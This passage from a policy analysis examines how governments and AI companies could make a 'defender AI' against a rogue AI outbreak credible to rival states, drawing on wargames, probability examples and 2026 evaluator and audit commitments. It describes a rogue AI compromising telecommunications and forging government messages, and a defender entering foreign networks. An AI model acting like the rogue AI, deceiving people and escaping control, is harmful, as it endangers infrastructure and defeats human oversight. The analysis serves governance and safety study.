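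The participants thought these responses were incompatible. The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking for its close cooperation on Chinese networks. Uncertainty about further attacks also pushed participants towards more aggressive responses. A few measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

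Even after learning that the attacker was a rogue AI, participants worried that China or another state would take advantage of the crisis, and they wanted ways to deter that. This complicates reassurance, because military movements meant to deter China could convince a Chinese government with no such plans that the outbreak was cover for an American attack. A Chinese government in the same position as the participants might put its forces on alert, which the Americans could take as evidence that China was behind the outbreak.

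In every run, participants said that China's cooperation would be vital against a rogue AI. They wanted a back channel to Beijing that the two governments had set up in advance. Participants in one run added that the rogue AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so the United States would need another way to communicate.

These exercises are evidence of what some Americans thought they would need. Nobody played the Chinese government, so the exercises could not test how it would read American messages or whether it would answer them. In the second turn, the designers also told participants that a rogue AI was responsible. In a real outbreak, officials might still be arguing about who was responsible after a week, and some might never accept that it was a rogue AI.

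### What to arrange before an outbreak

A real outbreak could make a rival more willing to accept a defender AI, because resisting help would harm the rival more. In an earlier example, this lowered the confidence the rival needed in the sponsor from 0.8 to 0.5. But the rival might also suspect that the sponsor had staged the outbreak.

Suppose there is a 2% chance of a genuine outbreak in any year, and a greedy sponsor adds a 4% chance of a staged one. An outbreak is then three times as likely if the sponsor is greedy as if it is benign. A rival that initially thought the sponsor was 60% likely to be benign would lower that estimate to 33% when an outbreak began, and would refuse the defender. If the rival could establish that the outbreak was genuine, its estimate would stay at 60% and it would accept. The most useful preparation may therefore be to give the rival its own means of examining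 a rogue AI and tracing its origin.

Most of the signals that could change the rival's opinion of the sponsor take too long to arrange in a crisis. Others could work within hours, but only if both governments had prepared for them:

| Signal | During an outbreak | What both sides need beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the defender will enter a network | Useful within minutes if the rival knows that it is genuine | A line that does not use the internet, codes exchanged in person, and staff on duty |
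| Evidence that a program is rogue AI | Useful within hours if the rival can test a sample | A detector the rival trusts, and agreed criteria |
| A request for permission to enter | Useful within hours if the rival has already decided its terms | A list of networks, and rules for what happens if the rival does not answer |
| Military restraint | Visible quickly but easy to misread | An agreement about which movements each side will avoid or explain |
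| A deposit, a new law or a record of good conduct | Too slow | Months or years of work |

The codes matter because a rogue AI could send false messages in either government's name. It might ask the rival to open a network, or tell the sponsor that the rival regards the defender as an act of war. The staff on duty also need authority to act. If a notice has to pass through several ministries before anyone can answer it, the defender may have entered the network, or the rogue AI may have left it, by the time the reply arrives.

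The agreement on military movements would be the hardest to reach, since neither government would want to leave itself open to attack. They could start by promising to explain certain alerts within an hour, which would leave their forces free to move. A greedy government could give a false explanation, but the other side would at least have a statement to compare with what it saw. Without that statement, it would have to guess whether the forces were guarding against opportunists or preparing to attack.

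Both governments would also benefit from rehearsing together. American and Chinese teams could play through the same simulated outbreak in separate rooms, exchange messages, and then compare what each side meant with what the other understood. If the Chinese team repeatedly mistook a defender's notice for a threat, the organisers could rewrite the notice and try again. Officials from the agencies most suspicious of the other country should take part, because they would probably influence the decision most in a real outbreak.

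## What changes when the sponsor is a company?

Companies build the most capable AI systems, so a company might sponsor a defender AI itself or build one for its government. It could make most of the promises that a state could make, although hotlines and joint exercises are for governments to arrange. But more kinds of people would hear those promises, and the company's government could prevent it from keeping them.

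### One announcement, several audiences

A company usually addresses its competitors, customers, investors, staff, own government and foreign governments in a single website post. Rosenstock (2023) warned in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that the same public signal can mean different things to different recipients, and that much work on AI ethics ignores who is sending a signal and to whom.

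In OpenAI's November 2026 post *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable AI should become relative to people. They also wrote that AI was strengthening "our national security", including defence against cyber threats. That would please an American official, but a Chinese official might take it as a sign that OpenAI's defensive systems serve the American state. Amodei has the same difficulty when he argues that if companies slowed down together, they could make AI safer "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Investors and American politicians may need to hear that, but Beijing would take it as a promise to stay ahead.

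### When a rival sees the company as part of the state

Foreign governments may not distinguish between a company and its state. Patell and Guest quote a 2025 study by Xiao, who found that Chinese military researchers discussing AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, regularly linked Google DeepMind's abilities to American state power. They would have far more reason to make that link with a program that breaks into computers.

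Patell and Guest point out that such a belief matters even if it is wrong. It is also partly right. The American government has awarded military AI contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and private contractors already build most American military systems. A government could buy a company's defender, or pass a law forcing the company to hand over control.

The rival therefore has to judge the government as well as the company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it is 90% sure the company is benign and 50% sure the government is, and that it sees a 25% chance of the government taking over the defender. The probability that the defender stays in benign hands is then

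0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8,

which is just enough for the rival to tolerate the defender in the earlier examples. If the chance of a takeover is more than 40%, the company cannot reach 0.8 even by proving beyond doubt that it is benign. Only the government can then provide the missing reassurance.

A company could at least make a government takeover easier to notice. Some technology companies have regularly published a statement that they have received no secret government orders, so that its absence would warn readers. A defender AI's sponsor could do the same, though a court might order it to keep publishing the statement. It could also divide the codes that control the defender among offices in several countries, so that no single government could seize them all.

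### Who can punish a company?

A company is easier to punish than a state, because foreign courts can fine a company or seize its property but usually cannot try a government for its official acts. Breaking into computers is also a crime in the United States and many other countries, so a company that promises its defender will enter foreign computers only by invitation is mostly promising to obey the law. Even a greedy company would readily make that promise, but it would risk prosecution by breaking it. However, the company's own government might authorise the intrusion, so the rival should ask which authorisations the company holds.

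Courts in the rival's country have little power over a company that has no business there. Investors have more, because they can sell their shares or replace the managers after a scandal. But investors want profits, and some would forgive an intrusion that brought in a large military contract.

Employees may be the best check on secret misuse, because some of them would have to take part in it and could refuse, resign or tell an outsider. Former employees also know which of the company's claims to doubt. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that former OpenAI safety researchers considered the company's terms for outside evaluators unacceptable. Employees are a weaker check if they share their government's fear of the rival. They will also become a weaker check as AI systems take over more of the work, because fewer people will know what the company is doing.

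### Proposals from 2023

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied Quek's four kinds of cost to AI. These were some of its examples:

- **Tying hands:** public commitments to test and evaluate AI models.
- **Sunk costs:** large investments in testing facilities.
- **Instalment costs:** continuing verification of AI systems, and accounting for the use of chips in data centres.
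- **Reducible costs:** investment in models whose workings people can understand more easily.

A greedy company would gladly pay for a testing facility or a model its own engineers understand better. Verification is a more promising signal, because a company with something to hide loses more when outsiders inspect it.

In September 2026 Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each said they expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for independent evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Verification itself developed more slowly. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. The problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development,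 so such tests could not have caught it.

Rosenstock doubted that stated commitments were the right thing to study. She argued that the people who write a company's ethical principles may mean them, but the principles can still be useless for predicting what the company will do, because its conduct also depends on competition and internal incentives. She recommended looking for signals that are hard to fake. A gazelle that leaps high in front of a predator shows that it would be hard to catch, because a slow gazelle can't do the same. Bright colours are easier to fake, so some harmless frogs have the colours of poisonous ones.

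She also suggested judging a company's general trustworthiness by the philosopher Karen Jones's account, in which a trustworthy company is competent at what others rely on it to do and treats their reliance as a compelling reason to do it. To apply this to a defender AI, a rival could look at how the company treats foreign customers in its ordinary business. If it delayed a profitable update because a foreign hospital needed more time to prepare, that might be better evidence of trustworthiness than a published principle, especially if the company had not expected anyone to notice.

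Rosenstock's most useful warning is that words can gradually lose their meaning. A seller who labels two kilograms of rice as five will soon be caught, but one who slightly shrinks a vaguer unit may not be. "Employee-like access", a phrase AI companies adopted in September 2026, is vague enough that a company might gradually reduce the access it gives without being caught.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

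Companies made or withdrew several public commitments in 2026. None concerned a defender AI, but they show how reliable different kinds of company promises are. In these cases, a greedy company is one that would sacrifice other people's safety for its own lead.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause AI development unilaterally. The decision is weak evidence of its motives, because either a greedy company or a benign one might have done the same. A greedy company could have made the commitments, lost nothing until the time came to pause, and then dropped them. A benign company might drop them because, if its competitors would carry on regardless, it could lose its lead by stopping and make nobody safer. The decision is better evidence about the commitments, which Anthropic could drop by changing its policy. A rival should assume that a company can withdraw a promise about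 its defender just as easily, unless it would lose a deposit or break a law by doing so.

In November, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

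Amodei's September essay contains a partial answer. He acknowledges that AI has begun to help build its successors at Anthropic and elsewhere, and he wants companies to slow down so that safety work can catch up. He also argues that refusing to build the technology would either deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, so Anthropic has looked for a middle way. This argument cannot settle the dispute, because a greedy company would find it just as convenient. Any sacrifices Anthropic makes are better evidence.

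### Letting evaluators in

The year's most substantial commitment was to let outsiders work inside the companies. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, whatever other companies did. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. He compared them to supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

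Altman soon made a similar pledge for OpenAI. According to AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had also called for embedded evaluators by 18 September. More than 100 people signed this open letter, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They asked for evaluators who did no other significant business with the company, had the same access as its highly privileged employees, and were safe from retaliation. Under their proposal, companies could redact reports, but only temporarily and to protect a few interests such as security and intellectual property.

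#### What Anthropic and OpenAI did

Anthropic has begun to carry out its pledge. On 15 October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, had started to receive employee-like access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's first assessment had started on 12 August, a month before the pledge. METR took no payment for it, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

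OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, which it named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their tasks are narrower. Transluce, for example, has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The terms for METR's first assessment at Anthropic and for Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) show how much the meaning of access can vary:

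| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff and time** | The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks | Six people for four months |
| **Talking to employees** | About fifteen interviews | Free discussion only with employees whom OpenAI has approved |
| **Publishing** | Anthropic may redact any information that is not public. | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. |
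| **Using what employees said** | No special rule reported | OpenAI must confirm it, or Apollo must establish it independently. |
| **Disclosing the limits** | METR may say that Anthropic has redacted something and whether its findings depend on it. | Apollo may explain how redactions and refusals affect its conclusions. |

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work existed yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but thought it fell short of Altman's pledge, which OpenAI's announcement did not mention. He also noted a report that OpenAI had considered buying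 Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work.

#### What a greedy company would have lost

METR's first results suggest that evaluators can hurt a company. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but it resembles what Rosenstock describes as a signal that misleads without being untrue. METR could not have pointed this out without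 access to the private report.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic on a more serious point. It accepted that the company's models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) said they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

The public still cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. A benign company would have that worry too, but a greedy one could give the same reason to hide anything embarrassing. METR's right to disclose the redactions makes such hiding harder, because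 readers at least know that something is missing.

Suppose that 80% of benign companies and 60% of greedy ones would accept evaluators on terms like OpenAI's. An observer who gave a company a 0.5 probability of being benign would raise it only to 0.57 after seeing the company accept. If requiring freer access to staff and internal messages cut the greedy share to 20% and left the benign share unchanged, the observer would raise the probability to 0.8. The details of access that Von Arx complained about may therefore matter more than the decision to admit evaluators.

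### Limits on capability

OpenAI's proposal of 30 November was more ambitious than its evaluator programme, but OpenAI gave up less by making it. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human ability, and to require adequate safeguards before each step up. A greedy company could make the same proposal and lose nothing unless its competitors agreed. It might even gain, because a company that had fallen behind could use a limit to hold back the leader, and a leader might welcome a general slowdown that preserved its advantage.

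The proposed yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it had to choose among ten equally likely ones, so a lower figure is better. OpenAI had already published a record of its models' perplexity earlier in November, which Mowshowitz called an excellent sign. Publishing it put the company at some disadvantage, because competitors could learn from it how fast OpenAI was improving.

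On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate. The exchange looks a little like GRIT, since each company disclosed something before the other had promised anything. But Kaplan objected to using perplexity as the measure. He argued that it misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily manipulate it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Such training can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text.

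Kaplan's objection may be self-serving, because the limit would restrain Anthropic among other companies, but it is also reasonable. Rosenstock made a similar point about measures in general, citing Goodhart's law: a measure stops being good once people are rewarded for meeting it. Outsiders can judge between the companies only if someone can check the companies' figures, and the evaluators who already work inside them could do that.

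### Auditors by the end of December

On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters. The agreement puts into practice the voluntary commitments in September's White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

A greedy company would have lost more by refusing than by agreeing. Refusal would have offended the government and drawn attention to the company, and a company that agrees can still look for a lenient auditor. Greedy and benign companies would therefore both agree (a pooling outcome), so the agreement doesn't show which of the six are benign. The companies also have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due. The auditors may still make all six safer, and their findings could later distinguish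 one company from another.

American voters may be glad that the White House supervises these companies, but a foreign government may take the supervision as evidence that the companies are part of the American state. A Chinese official who already believes this will see it as confirmation.

### Why companies can't simply agree

Companies that each fear losing their lead by slowing down alone could agree to slow down together, but antitrust law makes this risky. A company may decide independently to improve its products more slowly, but American law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to hold back better products can harm customers much as an agreement to raise prices does.

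On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, the subscribers claim that the companies' leaders in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Public support for the same policy is not necessarily an agreement, and the claim may fail. But companies that fear such lawsuits will be more careful about responding to each other's signals of restraint.

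To make a mutual promise to slow down credible, companies would have to announce what they intend to do, watch whether the others do it, and punish any that cheat. Cartels work the same way, so a private agreement may look more like an illegal one as it becomes more convincing.

Amodei had asked the American government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. Either position could be sincere or self-serving. A greedy company could blame the law for not making a promise it never wanted to make, or use a waiver to agree on rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow. Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

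Companies have two safer options. Each can make its own commitment, as Anthropic did with evaluators, and publicly ask the government to require the same of everyone. Evaluators could also check each company against its own published limits without passing its secrets to competitors. Neither guarantees that other companies will follow, so the first to act still takes a risk.

### What would carry over to a defender AI

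Antitrust law should be less of an obstacle to reassuring a rival state, because a promise from one company to a foreign government is not an agreement between competitors. It could become more of an obstacle if several companies built defenders and agreed on common limits. The companies would probably find limits on breaking into computers easier to justify than a general slowdown, because customers would lose less.

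Most of the commitments of 2026 would need changes before they could reassure a foreign rival:

| Commitment in 2026 | Version for a defender AI | What a greedy company would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | People whom the rival accepts can read the record of every foreign computer the defender enters. | The ability to spy without leaving evidence |
| A promise to pause | The company stops the defender after a serious breach until an outside panel clears it. | Little, unless withdrawing the promise also costs it a deposit |
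| Limits on capability | The company caps how many foreign computers the defender may enter per day. | Large, sudden attacks, if outsiders can check the count |
| Published perplexity figures | The company publishes how often the defender attacks harmless programs. | Little, unless the rival can compare the figures with its own records |
| Outside auditors | Auditors examine the company's government contracts and any orders to change the defender. | Secret cooperation with its government, if the auditors see everything |

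Evaluators are the most useful of these, but the present ones would not satisfy a suspicious foreign government. METR is an American organisation, and Anthropic chose it. A rival would want evaluators from its own country or a neutral one, and the company's government might refuse to let them in. Besides seeing the finished system, the evaluators would need to know who can change its targets and whether anyone has done so, because Apollo's argument that risk depends on the procedures around a model applies strongly to a defender.

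Anthropic withheld evidence from METR's readers mainly to keep it from competitors, but the sponsor of a defender AI would also have to keep its methods from rogue AI. The evaluators could show the rival the evidence in person, on computers not connected to any network, and publish only their conclusions. A greedy company would then find it harder to use secrecy as an excuse, because the rival would have seen the unpublished evidence.

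Unlike a state, a company could also give the defender away, by transferring it to a separate organisation in a neutral country, with directors from several states and its own staff and computers. A benign company would lose income and some control but still have the protection, while a greedy one would lose the weapon, provided that it kept no copy. The company's home government would probably have to approve the transfer, and could refuse if it wanted the defender for itself.
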